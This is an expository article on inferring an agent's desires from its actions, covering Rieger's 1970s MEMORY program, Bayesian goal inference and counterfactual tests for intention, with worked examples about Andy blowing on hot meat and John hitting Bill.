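# Inferring an agent's desires from its actions: motivational inference and inverse reinforcement learning

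## The problem of reading wants from actions

Inferring desires from actions means working out what an agent wants from what it does. People do this all day, mostly without noticing. Psychologists study how they do it, and computer scientists have written programs that attempt it, at first so that machines could follow simple stories and more recently so that they could learn what people value. Rieger's *Conceptual Memory* (1974), a Stanford thesis about a program for understanding everyday sentences, works through an example in which Andy blows on a piece of hot meat. Anyone who hears this concludes that Andy wants the meat to be cooler, although the sentence doesn't mention what he wants.

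This conclusion is harder to reach than it seems, because blowing on meat has many effects. The meat cools and its surface dries a little, the steam drifts sideways, the gravy ripples, Andy has less air in his lungs, his glasses may fog, and the person across the table learns that supper is too hot to eat. Andy probably wanted one of these effects, perhaps two, and an observer somehow disregards the rest.

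People also infer desires quickly. Malle and Holbrook (2012) presented people with a wide range of behaviours, either described in words or shown on video, and measured how likely and how fast they were to make four kinds of inference. Across five studies, people inferred whether an act was intentional and what the actor desired more readily than what the actor believed, and they inferred personality least readily. These quick inferences are not necessarily accurate. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares the task with vision, in which the brain has to infer a three-dimensional scene from a flat image. In both cases, many causes could have produced the limited evidence, so the observer has to rely on a good deal of prior knowledge.

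### Actions, results, wants and beliefs

An action is something the agent does, and a result is a state or event that the action causes. Blowing is Andy's action; the cooler meat and the displaced steam are results. The line between the two depends partly on how one describes the episode. "Andy cooled the meat" reports the same movement of the lips as "Andy blew on the meat", but its verb includes a result, so an observer who describes the episode that way has already partly decided what Andy wanted. Philosophers similarly say that behaviour can be intentional under one description and not under another. For example, Andy cooled the meat on purpose, but the same breath fogged his glasses, which he did not intend. The boundary can still be awkward to draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the philosopher Donald Davidson's example of a man who deliberately causes himself to trip.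 Whatever he did to cause the trip was intentional, but the tripping itself, which he foresaw, was involuntary. In this report's usage, the tripping is a result that he wanted.

A want, or desire, is a state of the world that the agent is disposed to bring about. This definition is deliberately thin. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account of this type, in which desire is whatever combines with belief to generate action, and no particular feeling has to go with it. This suits an observer, who can see Andy blow but can't see how he feels. But some philosophers hold that a person who judges an act good or obligatory may do it without any prior desire to, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their complaint that theories which define desire by action cannot tell such a judgment from a desire. Andy's blowing looks the same whether he longs to cool his daughter's supper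 or only thinks he ought to, and in the thin sense he wants the meat cooler either way. An observer would need other evidence to tell longing from duty.

Most of what Andy wants, perhaps including a new bicycle, has no bearing on what he is doing now. A goal is a want that guides a particular action or plan, and a plan is a series of actions that the agent expects to lead to some goal. Andy's plan is to blow on the meat, test it with his lip, and bite. Cool meat is a goal on the way to a further one, since he presumably wants it cool so that he can eat it. A side effect is any result that the agent did not act in order to bring about, whether or not he foresaw it. If Andy's glasses fog, that is a side effect even if he knew it would happen.

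Most of the difficulty comes from the agent's beliefs. In Rieger's example, John eats a spoiled hamburger. Spoiled meat makes people ill, as most adults know, so illness is a probable result. If John didn't know the meat was bad, he wanted a meal and the illness was bad luck. If he did know, a hearer has to reconsider what he wanted. Rieger supplies context that would settle the question: "Mary wanted to end it all. She ate a spoiled hamburger." Mary does the same thing as John, but the hearer now assumes she knew the meat was spoiled and so infers that she wanted the illness.

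An action is evidence about a want and a belief jointly. To infer the want, an observer has to assume something about the belief, and the simplest assumption is that the actor knows whatever the observer knows. The quick judgements that Malle and Holbrook measured, in which people inferred desires faster than beliefs, would be safe wherever that assumption holds, as it often does. Baker and colleagues describe experiments in which infants between six and twelve months old watched shapes move about a screen. Given any two of the surroundings, the action and the goal, the infants could work out the third. This scheme leaves out beliefs, and therefore cases like the spoiled hamburger, because it treats the agent as if it saw its surroundings as they are. Baker and colleagues build their own models on the same simplification.

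### The formal tools

Later methods formalize all this using a few shared mathematical tools. The meat example is enough to introduce them. The numbers below are invented.

A Markov decision process models choice over time using a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on what happened earlier. Suppose the meat on Andy's fork is either hot or cool, and at each turn he can blow, wait or bite. Blowing on hot meat cools it with probability 0.8, waiting cools it with probability 0.2, and cool meat stays cool. Biting ends the episode.

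To explain what Andy does, the model has to use these chances as Andy believes them to be. If he thought that blowing on meat heated it, as it does an ember, his blowing would suggest that he wanted the meat hotter. And if he couldn't tell whether the meat was still hot, he would have to act on an estimate of the state. The partially observable Markov decision process extends the model to cover this case, but it is much harder to compute with.

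A reward function represents what an agent wants, and how much, by giving a number to each state or action. Suppose Andy's gives 10 for biting into cool meat, −5 for biting into hot meat, and −1 for every turn he spends blowing or waiting. These numbers show how he trades one want against another, which a list of his wants (cool meat, no burnt tongue, supper soon) would not. A simple goal can also be written as a reward function. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, each step carries a small penalty until the agent reaches the goal, so a rational agent takes the shortest path there.

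A policy is a rule for which action the agent takes, or how probably, in each state. To find the best one for Andy, compare the value of his options, where the value of an action is the total reward he can expect if he takes it now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Call the value of blowing on hot meat V. Blowing costs 1; with probability 0.8 it leads to cool meat, which is worth 10; with probability 0.2 the meat is still hot and he is back where he began. Hence

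V = −1 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × V,

which gives V = 8.75. Waiting comes to −1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 8.75 = 8, and biting at once to −5. The best policy is to blow while the meat is hot and bite when it is cool.

An agent that followed this policy without fail would never wait, although waiting is only slightly worse. Real people do wait, through distraction or habit or because they have misjudged the meat. Noisy-rational choice allows for this by making better actions more probable without making them certain:

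P(action | state) = exp(β × value of the action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions.

This formula is usually called the softmax, and β (beta) sets how closely the agent keeps to the best option. With β = 1, Andy blows about 68 per cent of the time, waits about 32 per cent, and bites into hot meat less than once in a million turns. With β = 4, he blows 95 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, the values hardly affect his choice, and he burns his mouth on roughly one turn in nine. At β = 0, he picks among the three at random. Much of the formula's appeal is that it makes larger mistakes rarer. Andy often waits but rarely bites, because waiting loses 0.75 compared with blowing, while biting loses 13.75.

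The observer also has to choose β, and no single value suits every agent. Baker and colleagues note that a high β fits efficient behaviour very well but erratic behaviour very badly, while a low β fits nearly all behaviour moderately well but none of it closely. An observer who sets β too high will treat a single mistake as strong evidence of an unusual desire.

All of this runs from wants to actions. Bayes' rule turns it round. In the form that Baker and colleagues give it,

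P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

The last factor is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone saw the agent move. The factor before it is the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions if the agent had that goal, which noisy-rational choice supplies. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Multiplying the two factors for each candidate goal, then scaling the products so that they add up to 1, gives the posterior, the probability of each goal after the observation.

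Andy might want cool meat to eat, in which case he blows on it with probability 0.68, as above. He might want hot meat, in which case blowing on it would be odd. Or he might want to see the steam swirl.

| What Andy might want | Prior | Chance that he blows | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool meat to eat | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.408 | 0.92 |
| Hot meat to eat | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.04 |
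| Swirling steam | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.04 |

The wish for swirling steam predicts the breath better than the wish for cool meat does, but it is still much less probable, because few people have that wish at supper. If Andy is a small child who has just discovered steam, however, an observer might set the priors at 0.40 for cool meat, 0.20 for hot meat and 0.40 for steam. Steam then becomes the most probable wish, at 56 per cent, although the observed breath is the same. The conclusion is only as reliable as the priors, which come from what the observer already knows about people in general or Andy in particular.

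The value of β also matters here, because Andy's behaviour is evidence about his wants only to the extent that his wants shape it. If he acted at random, he would blow one time in three whatever he wanted, so every likelihood would be the same and the posterior would equal the prior.

### From results to wants, or from wants to actions

There are two broad ways to infer Andy's desire from his breath. The first, used in Rieger's program, is to predict the action's probable results and propose each as something he may have wanted. The second is to start from wants he might have, work out how an agent with each of them would behave, and see which best predicts what he did. Bayesian goal inference, as in the table, takes the second approach, as does inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a whole reward function from behaviour.

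An observer who starts from an action's results does not have to list possible desires in advance, because knowledge of cause and effect produces the list: cooler meat, moved steam, emptier lungs. But the list is too long, and causal knowledge alone does not show which items to remove. Rieger was clear about this and treated the predicted results only as candidates for what the actor had in mind. Starting from wants gives the observer a ranking, but the observer has to supply the candidates, a prior for each of them and a model of how the agent chooses. The observer cannot infer a desire that is missing from the candidates, however well it would have explained the action.

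The two methods also differ in how they treat actions that Andy did not take. Suppose he has a cold slice of meat next to the hot one, but still blows on the hot one. The probable results of blowing are the same as before, so starting from results again suggests that he wanted the hot piece cooler. Someone who starts from wants will notice that Andy could have picked up the cold slice if he merely wanted cool meat to eat. Blowing is now less likely under that want, so the probability shifts towards others, such as preferring this particular piece, liking his meat warm but not scalding, or wanting to cool it for somebody else.

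## Rieger's program: treating each predicted result as a possible want

Rieger wrote MEMORY, his thesis program, at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the early 1970s. It was one of three programs in MARGIE, a system for handling everyday English. Chris Riesbeck's analyser turned each sentence into a graph of its meaning, MEMORY drew conclusions from the graph, and a generator turned graphs back into English. The system was tiny by later standards, with 300 to 400 words in the analyser's dictionary and about 300 facts in MEMORY at the start.

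The purpose was to produce sensible replies. Rieger and his thesis supervisor, Roger Schank, gave examples in *Inference and the Computer Understanding of Natural Language* (Schank and Rieger, 1973). If someone typed "John went to the store", the system should ask what he wanted to buy. If someone mentioned going out to buy aspirin for a cold, it might suggest chicken soup instead. To reply in this way, a program has to guess at desires the speaker hasn't mentioned.

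### Meaning graphs

MEMORY took its input in Conceptual Dependency rather than English. Schank devised this notation to represent what a sentence means, regardless of its wording. It breaks verbs down into a few primitive actions and links these to objects, states and one another. Schank and Rieger listed fourteen primitive actions, and MEMORY used eleven. PROPEL means applying physical force to something, INGEST means taking something into the body, and ATRANS means transferring something like possession or ownership. "John bought a book" becomes two ATRANS actions, each causing the other: somebody gives John the book, and John gives somebody money. Since eating and drinking both become INGEST, a programmer can write one set of rules about its consequences instead of a separate set for each verb.

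The notation also separates an action from its result when an English verb, like "cooled" or "hurt", combines them. In the graph for "John hurt Mary", John does something unspecified, and this causes Mary's health to decline. In the graph for "John hit Bill", John propels an object towards Bill, and this causes the object to touch him. The analyser had therefore already separated the action from any result contained in the verb before the sentence reached MEMORY.

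### Inference as a reflex

Rieger believed that people draw conclusions from everything they hear, whether or not they have a use for those conclusions. His article *Understanding Conceptual Inference* (1975) illustrates this with the sentence "Earlier that evening, Mary said she had killed herself." A reader who takes "herself" to mean Mary immediately notices a contradiction, which requires inferring that Mary died when she killed herself, that she stayed dead, and that she must have been alive to speak. The reader had no reason to look for a contradiction, so Rieger concluded that people make such inferences automatically.

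MEMORY worked on the same principle. It tried to draw sixteen classes of inference from every part of every sentence, unprompted. Some filled in missing details, such as what John hit Bill with, and others estimated how long a state would last. In resultative inference, the program predicted the states that an action would probably cause. For example, if Mary hit Pete with a rock, Pete probably got hurt. In motivational inference, it conjectured that the actor wanted those states. If John pointed out to Mary that she hadn't done her chores, she may have felt guilty, so John may have wanted her to feel that way.

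Schank and Rieger compared conceptual inference to the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which argues from "A implies B" and "B" to "A", and they remarked that Sherlock Holmes made good use of it. Motivational inference has this form: people who want their meat cooler blow on it; Andy blew on his meat; therefore he wanted it cooler. The conclusion could be false even if the premises are true, because people also blow on meat for other reasons. Schank and Rieger therefore wanted the program to attach a degree of belief to each conclusion and to record the reasons for it, in case they later turned out to be wrong.

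### The procedure

Rieger stored the program's knowledge of cause and effect in what he called inference molecules, which were small programs in the language LISP. Each predicate in the notation had its own molecule. NEGCHANGE, for example, is the predicate for something getting worse, as when a person's health declines. Its molecule contained four rules:

- A person who has suffered a setback probably wants to recover from it.
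- Anyone who dislikes that person probably becomes happier.
- If somebody else caused the setback, the sufferer probably feels badly towards him.
- If the thing that got worse is a piece of property, the owner may be angry with whoever damaged it.

A rule produces a conclusion only if its tests succeed. For instance, the rule about enemies does nothing unless the program has stored the fact that somebody dislikes the sufferer.

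Every conclusion becomes a new structure in memory, with a number called STRENGTH for the degree of belief in it. The program calculates STRENGTH by multiplying the rule's own factor by the STRENGTH of every structure the rule relied on. It then multiplies the result by a rough score for significance, and if the product is below 0.25, it stops pursuing the conclusion. If every rule had a factor of 0.9, relied on a single uncertain structure, and produced conclusions of full significance, the fourteenth conclusion in a line of inference would be the first to fall below the threshold.

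The program seldom cut off any inferences. Rieger thought his significance scores were too crude to justify excluding conclusions that might prove interesting, and he doubted whether a theory like his should have a cut-off at all. The program also had a limit of fifteen levels of inference, but it had so few rules that it rarely got that far.

The program has to determine what an action caused before it can infer that the actor wanted those results, so it cannot make motivational inferences during this first expansion. Rieger therefore gave the job to a separate procedure, POSTSCAN, which runs after the expansion has finished. POSTSCAN searches the list of structures for actions. For each action A, it identifies the actor and collects every state that A caused, whatever those states caused, and so on down the chain. For each result R in this collection, it adds the conjecture that the actor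 wanted R and records that this want may have caused A.

The program then goes over all its structures again, old and new, because a rule that failed the first time may succeed now that the program has inferred some wants. It repeats the cycle until nothing new turns up. Leaving out the parts that work out whom a sentence refers to, the procedure looks like this:

```
queue = the structures in the sentence's meaning graph

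repeat:
    # Expansion: what follows from what?
    level = 0
    while queue is not empty and level < 15:
        next_queue = empty
        for each structure S in queue:
            for each new conclusion N from the molecule for S:
                strength(N) = rule's factor
                              × strengths of all N's reasons
                compare N with memory; merge it with any match
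                if strength(N) × significance(N) >= 0.25:
                    add N to next_queue
        queue = next_queue
        level = level + 1

    # POSTSCAN: what might the actor have wanted?
    for each action A, with actor P:
        for each R that A caused, directly or through other results:
            if P could have known the facts that lead from A to R:
                add WANT(P, R)
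                add "WANT(P, R) may have caused A"

    queue = all structures so far, old and new

until a whole round adds nothing
```

The condition on what P could have known stands for several checks that Rieger added on the actor's knowledge and intentions. Apart from these checks, the step from action to desire is simple. If Andy blew on the hot meat, a rule predicts that the meat will become cooler, and POSTSCAN adds that Andy may have wanted it cooler. Only the prediction uses knowledge about breath and meat. POSTSCAN puts WANT in front of each predicted result and uses no information about Andy's tastes or what people generally want.

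This simple step worked on Rieger's examples partly because MEMORY had so few rules. It had about 25 molecules, typically with three or four rules each, or roughly 75 to 100 rules in all. Probably none of them concerned swirling steam, rippling gravy or fogged glasses, so the program would not have taken these for Andy's purpose. Rieger considered these rules a token beginning, but each new rule about the effects of breath would have given Andy another possible want. As the program got better at predicting results, it would have relied more on the checks to remove wants that no one had.

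Rieger wrote that if someone acts knowing what the results will be, then a desire for one or more of those results motivated the action. An observer can therefore conclude that Andy wanted at least one of the results on the list, but not that he wanted any particular one. POSTSCAN goes further than this principle by writing a separate conjecture for each result.

Rieger accepted this overproduction because he thought it "safer to be wasteful than to be too frugal". The program can discount a mistaken want later, but if it omits a real one, it also loses everything that would have followed from it. From "John hit Mary", for example, the program can use its rules about force and contact to infer that Mary got hurt, but not how John and Mary get on. To infer that John was angry with her, it must first suppose that he wanted her hurt. Rieger wanted sensible guesses about what people are trying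 to do because such guesses help to connect one sentence of a story with another. He wasn't trying to uncover motives that the actor himself couldn't have explained.

POSTSCAN can also handle an action that someone only wants to perform. Rieger's example is "John wanted an aspirin." The graph represents John as wanting to INGEST the aspirin, and the program infers that if he did, the aspirin would be in his stomach and his health would improve. It then conjectures that he wants the aspirin because he wants these results. If he wants his health to improve, something may be wrong with it, so the program can eventually generate the question "What happened to him?"

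### Mary, John and Bill

The longest worked example in both the thesis and the article is "Mary kissed John because he hit Bill." Bill has taken Mary's book, and the program has stored the fact that Mary dislikes him. The sentence gives the hitting as the cause of the kissing but leaves out the steps in between, so the program has to find them.

The program works from both ends. Starting from the hitting, it first fills in the unspecified object as John's hand. It infers that the contact was forceful because John propelled the hand, and that Bill suffered slight harm because one of the things in contact is a person. Mary dislikes Bill, so by the rule about enemies, his misfortune may have made her happier. The program then traces her happiness back to John's action and infers that she may have begun to feel warmly towards him.

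Starting from the kissing, the program infers that Mary's lips probably touched John because she felt warmly towards him. It reaches the same conclusion from the event on the other side of the "because", so it merges the two copies and records that it has explained that link. Rieger called such a match a point of contact and measured understanding largely by how many a program could find.

The finished chain has six structures. The labels are the program's own, and the last column shows the WANT entries in the printout.

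| Structure | What it stands for | STRENGTH | Who may have wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0024 | John propels his hand towards Bill | 1.0 | – |
| C0052 | The hand strikes Bill with force | 0.9 | John |
| C0055 | Bill's physical state gets worse | 0.855 | John |
| C0061 | Mary becomes happier | none given | – |
| C0068 | Mary feels warmly towards John | 0.95 | John |
| C0032 | Mary's lips touch John | 1.0 | John, Mary |

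The first few STRENGTH values illustrate the multiplication. The program treats the action as certain, and the rule about forceful contact evidently has a factor of 0.9. The rule about harm has a factor of 0.95, so the STRENGTH falls to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Mary's warm feeling has a STRENGTH of 0.95 because the program keeps the higher value when it merges two copies of a conclusion. In this case, the higher value came from the kiss.

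POSTSCAN infers that John may have wanted to strike Bill hard, to harm him, to win Mary's affection, and to have her kiss him. It also infers that Mary wanted her lips to touch John. Rieger interprets this entry as Mary wanting John to know that she liked him, but the entry records only the contact. The printout has no WANT entry for Mary's happiness, although her happiness comes between Bill's injury and her affection in the chain. The knowledge check may have excluded it, but it is hard to see how John could have aimed at her affection without foreseeing that the blow would please her.

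The printout also contains a WANT for Bill. It comes from the NEGCHANGE rule, which infers from a person's situation that someone who has suffered a setback wants to recover. POSTSCAN didn't produce it, because POSTSCAN infers desires from behaviour and Bill hasn't done anything.

John's possible wants suggest quite different stories. If he mainly wanted to harm Bill, Mary's affection was a pleasant surprise. If he wanted to impress Mary, hurting Bill was a means to that, and John might have been equally happy to get her book back peacefully. He might also have wanted both. The sentence is compatible with all of these, and the program keeps the conjectures without choosing among them. Further sentences might help to rule some out. For example, if John had never heard about the book or about Mary's dislike of Bill, he could hardly have expected to please her.

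The STRENGTH values do not indicate which result John wanted either, because they measure how likely each state is to have come about. The kiss has a value of 1.0 because the sentence reports it, yet it is the least plausible of John's supposed aims. Few people throw a punch to get a kiss, and John would have had to foresee five steps, the last of which was up to Mary.

The kiss is on John's list only because it happened. If the sentence had been "Mary slapped John because he hit Bill", and the program had found a chain of causes leading to the slap, it would have proposed that John wanted to be slapped. An observer who works back from results can always make this mistake, because he knows how things turned out and the actor had to choose without knowing. Rieger's checks would probably have rejected the slap as a want, since one of them counts against the idea that people want bad things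 for themselves. The kiss would have been harder to reject, because John might well have liked it.

### What readers infer

Rieger presented all this as a theory of how understanding might work, so we can ask whether people do anything similar. In *On-Line Processing Of Pragmatic Inferences*, Seifert, Robertson and Black (1982) tested which inferences people draw while reading a story, rather than afterwards when questioned about it.

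They wrote sixteen short stories about everyday episodes like going to a restaurant or robbing a store. Each story contained a statement of a goal, a plan, an action and a state, and each of these statements came just before a target sentence. "John was hungry" states a goal, for instance, and the target after it is "John hurried to a restaurant." The experimenters left some of the statements out. If readers then had to infer the missing information in order to make sense of the target, they should take longer to read it. The average reading times, in seconds, were as follows:

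| Statement before the target | First experiment: left out | First experiment: included | Second experiment: left out | Second experiment: included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1.660 | 1.550 | 1.764 | 1.613 |
| Plan | 1.626 | 1.601 | 1.720 | 1.626 |
| Action | 1.595 | 1.448 | not tested | not tested |
| State | 1.538 | 1.487 | 1.536 | 1.490 |

In the first experiment, readers slowed down significantly when a goal or an action was missing, but not when a plan or a state was. Seifert and colleagues suspected that the plans had been too predictable. Someone who reads that John is hungry may think of a restaurant straight away, whether or not the story mentions one. In the second experiment they used less typical plans, and readers slowed down significantly when a plan was missing, but still not when a state was.

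Afterwards, readers rated how well they recognised statements on a scale from 1 to 7. They tended to think they had read the missing goals, plans and actions, which scored between 4.75 and 4.95 in the first experiment, while missing states scored only 3.62. In the second experiment, missing goals scored 5.28, missing plans 5.69 and missing states 3.97.

These findings fit the part of Rieger's theory that concerns goals, since readers seem to infer what a character wants as they read, without being asked. But MEMORY infers wants by first predicting the states that an action leads to, and Seifert and colleagues found no sign that readers routinely infer states. People can supply this information when asked, even in the middle of a story, so they evidently have the knowledge but don't always use it.

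The result is less damaging to Rieger than it might appear, because of the kind of state the experimenters chose. One of their examples is "John had silverware", which is not a reason to go to a restaurant. Cooler meat, by contrast, is both a result of Andy's blowing and his goal, so a reader who infers the goal has already thought of the state. Seifert and colleagues allow that readers may reliably infer some important states. Their data also don't exclude a small effect for the others. In both experiments, readers took about 0.05 seconds longer when a state was missing. That is twice the delay for missing plans in the first experiment, and the effect for plans proved real with better materials.

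The experiments suggest that readers work out the few states that matter to someone's purposes and ignore most of the rest, whereas MEMORY predicts everything it can and looks for purposes later. In *Understanding Conceptual Inference*, Rieger says that he did not intend the theory as an "adequate or verifiable model" of how these processes might actually occur in humans, so the order of the program's steps is not a claim about people. But he also conjectures there that the sixteen classes lie at the core of human inference, and that general intelligence requires spontaneous inference in large quantities. Selective readers are a problem for that conjecture, but not for POSTSCAN as a method for a machine, which can list every result before checking which ones someone might have wanted.

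## Telling wanted results from accidents and side effects

POSTSCAN's rule is that an actor may have wanted whatever his action predictably caused. On its own, this rule produces too many inferred desires. When Rieger ran MEMORY on the sentence "John hit Mary", the program generated five possible desires: that John wanted his hand to touch Mary, to strike her with force, to hurt her, to make her feel badly towards him, and to make her want to get better. Most hearers would accept the first three. John could easily have foreseen the fourth result, but he probably regretted it. The fifth is hard to believe, although Rieger kept it because it might make sense in a story like "Mary was hysterical. John slapped her."

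### Rieger's checks

Rieger called the bare rule a first approximation and added three checks. The first concerns what the actor knew. MEMORY stores the reasons for each conclusion, so before it proposes that John wanted some result, it can check whether John had access to each reason for predicting that result. In the spoiled hamburger example, the program predicts that John will be ill partly because the meat is spoiled. If John could not have known this, the program doesn't infer that he wanted to be ill.

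The program usually can't tell whether an actor knew what would result. "John ate a spoiled hamburger" doesn't indicate what John knew, and Rieger thought that modelling another person's knowledge in any detail would require enormous amounts of data. In doubtful cases the program therefore assumes that the actor had the same information it has, and so it wrongly treats the illness as something John wanted. Better data would help with the hamburger but not with Andy's glasses, because Andy knows that his breath will fog them.

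The second check looks for peculiar wants. MEMORY has small programs called normality molecules, which score how well a new conclusion fits the program's stored knowledge of the world. People do not normally want bad things to happen to them, so "John wanted to be ill" gets a low score. The program then looks for a weak assumption behind the conclusion (one with a STRENGTH below 0.5) and cuts the STRENGTH of both the assumption and the want to a quarter. If the assumption that John knew the meat was spoiled had a STRENGTH of 0.4, it drops to 0.1. Both that assumption and the conclusion that John wanted to be ill are now in doubt, as they would be for a sensible hearer.

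Rieger also allowed for unusual people: a normality molecule could take into account that John is a masochist before rejecting his desire to suffer. But the check rules out only abnormal wants, and most side effects are not bad enough that wanting them would be abnormal. For example, it gives no reason to reject the idea that Andy wanted the steam to drift sideways.

Sometimes no weak assumption explains the result. If Bill drops his camera, for example, he almost certainly knew that dropping it could break it. The program then infers that the action itself was an accident and marks it as non-volitional. It reduces the STRENGTH of any wants it has already inferred from the action to almost zero and infers no more from it.

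This third check fails when someone knowingly accepts a bad side effect. Suppose Mary runs into a burning house to fetch her child. She knows she will get burnt, but people don't normally want burns, so the program would classify her running in as an accident. It would then discard her desire to save the child along with her supposed desire for burns. A programmer could write an exception for rescues, but would also need exceptions for dentistry, marathons and every other unpleasant thing people put up with for the sake of something else.

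When someone causes a result he probably didn't want, Rieger's checks allow for two explanations: he didn't know it would happen, or he didn't mean to act. Neither fits Mary, who knew about the burns and meant to run in. Rieger's principle that someone who knows the results and means to act wants at least one of them still holds for her, but his checks can't show which one she wanted.

### Two bombers

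The philosopher Michael Bratman discusses two such cases in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). The Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because killing the children will frighten the enemy into surrender. The Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions factory. He knows that his bombs will also kill the children in the school next to it, and he regards their deaths as a terrible side effect of destroying the factory.

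Rieger's checks would treat the children's deaths the same way in both cases, since both men know the children will die and drop their bombs deliberately. But the two would behave differently if circumstances changed. If the enemy evacuated the school the night before, the Strategic Bomber would still attack the factory, whereas the Terror Bomber would have to reconsider his plan. Bratman also points out that they plan differently. The Terror Bomber has to work out how to make sure the children die, and he can't order a troop movement that would prompt the enemy to evacuate them. The Strategic Bomber doesn't need to ensure their deaths, so he could order the movement.

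Under one counterfactual test, an agent intended a result if he would have chosen a different action had this one not produced it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the test with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob knew that the car would burn, but he would have lit the fire even if it would have spared the car, so he did not intend to destroy it. He did intend to collect the money, because he would not have lit the fire if he had not expected the payout.

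To imagine that the fire doesn't produce the money, we can suppose either that the insurer refuses to pay or that it pays Bob whether or not he lights the fire. Either way, the fire gains him nothing, so the choice doesn't matter in a simple case like this. The formal versions of the test differ in which supposition they use.

### A model of how people judge intentions

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) uses the test to model human judgements. It represents a decision as an influence diagram, a network whose nodes stand for the agent's choices, the states that follow from them, and the value he places on those states. The model computes the agent's best policy and the best outcome he can foresee from it. It then deletes some nodes and recomputes the best policy. If the policy changes, and deleting only some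 of those nodes would not have changed it, the agent intended the deleted outcomes. Any other outcome he foresaw is a side effect.

The researchers applied this to trolley problems. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can throw a switch to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one man. If the model deletes the man, the best policy is still to throw the switch, so the agent did not intend the man's death. If it deletes the five people, the agent has no reason to throw the switch, so he intended to save them. In another version, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley will stop only if it hits the man. Here the model implies that the agent intended to hit the man but not to kill him, because the agent would have thrown the switch even if the man would survive the collision.

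These calculations require the agent's values, which an observer rarely knows. The researchers therefore gave the model a range of possible values with prior probabilities, including a small chance that the agent wants people dead. The model repeatedly draws a set of values at random, calculates what an agent with those values would do, and keeps the draw only if that matches what the agent did. The most common intentions among the remaining draws are the most probable.

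To see whether people reason similarly, the researchers recruited 100 participants online and told them about Hank, who throws the switch. The story had eleven versions, with one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, on each track. Participants said whether Hank's action was morally permissible, whether he threw the switch in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. In every version, more participants thought he acted to save people than thought he acted to kill them, although he did both. They were most inclined to think he meant to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when his brother was on the side track.

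The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at R = 0.97. It had five adjustable parameters, one of which made a brother worth as much as 30 strangers, but a version with three still reached 0.95. Because these are averages over a narrow family of stories, they are better evidence about which factors affect people's judgements than about how any one person reaches a judgement. The model does improve on Rieger's normality check by treating a desire for someone's death as rare instead of ruling it out, so an observer can infer that desire if the action is hard to explain without it.

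### Did John hit Bill to win Mary's affection?

MEMORY inferred from "Mary kissed John because he hit Bill" that John may have wanted both to harm Bill and to win Mary's affection. The test for the second desire is whether John would still have hit Bill if doing so had made no difference to Mary's feelings about him.

The answer depends on what John values, so consider three possible Johns. Throwing a punch has a value of −2 for each of them, because of sore knuckles and trouble with the neighbours. This value and the others in the table are invented. Suppose that Mary will warm to John only if he is responsible for Bill's injury. If Bill fell downstairs instead, she would be pleased but no warmer towards John. This assumption follows the reasoning of MEMORY, which inferred her affection after tracing her happiness back to John's action.

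| | Value of Bill's injury | Value of Mary's affection | John hits Bill | John holds back, but Bill gets hurt anyway | John holds back, but Mary likes him anyway | John holds back, but both happen anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry John | 10 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Lovesick John | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| John with both motives | 10 | 10 | 18 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Angry John gets a utility of 8 by hitting Bill and would get 10 if Bill were hurt without John hitting him, so he intended the injury. He would still hit Bill if Mary's affection were guaranteed, so her affection is a side effect, even if he foresaw it. Lovesick John would have no reason to hit Bill if Mary's affection were guaranteed, so he intended to win her affection.

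The simple test fails when John has both motives. If Bill were going to be hurt anyway, John would still hit him to win Mary, and if Mary were going to like John anyway, he would still hit Bill to hurt him. Testing each result separately would imply that John intended neither, although each was a good enough reason for the punch.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, raise this problem with a murderer called Louis, who plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are going to have lunch. Louis wants both of them dead. If Rufus were wearing a bomb-proof vest, Louis would still plant the bomb for Sibella, and the other way round. Their solution is to test sets of results instead of single ones. An agent who does action *a* intends to affect a result if it belongs to some set S that meets two conditions:

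1. EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, with every result in S fixed as *a* would have left it), for some alternative action *b*.
2. No smaller set contained in S meets the first condition.

EU is expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by how probable the agent thinks they are. The first condition means that once the agent is sure of everything in S, some other action is at least as good. For the John with both motives, Bill's injury and Mary's affection meet this condition together, since 20 is more than 18, but neither meets it alone, so he intended both. The second condition excludes side effects. For angry John, guaranteeing both results would also meet the first condition, but guaranteeing the injury alone is enough, so Mary's affection isn't intended. The deletion test of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues has a similar minimality condition and gives the same answer here.

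This definition requires the observer to decide which alternatives to compare the action with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man choosing between two jobs that each pay $1,000. The first would impress his girlfriend, and the second would please his parents. He takes the first. If the alternative is having no job, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is the second job, he intended only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way. Both descriptions seem right, and which one is more useful depends on what the observer wants to explain.

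The results also depend on how the observer describes the situation. According to the table, lovesick John did not intend Bill's injury, which seems odd because he punched Bill to please Mary. The table gives this result because an injury from a fall would not have helped John. He needed to be the one who hurt Bill, and the table has no separate entry for that. The trolley on the loop track presents a similar problem. The agent intended the man's death if the observer uses one variable for both hitting and killing him, but only the collision if the observer uses two.

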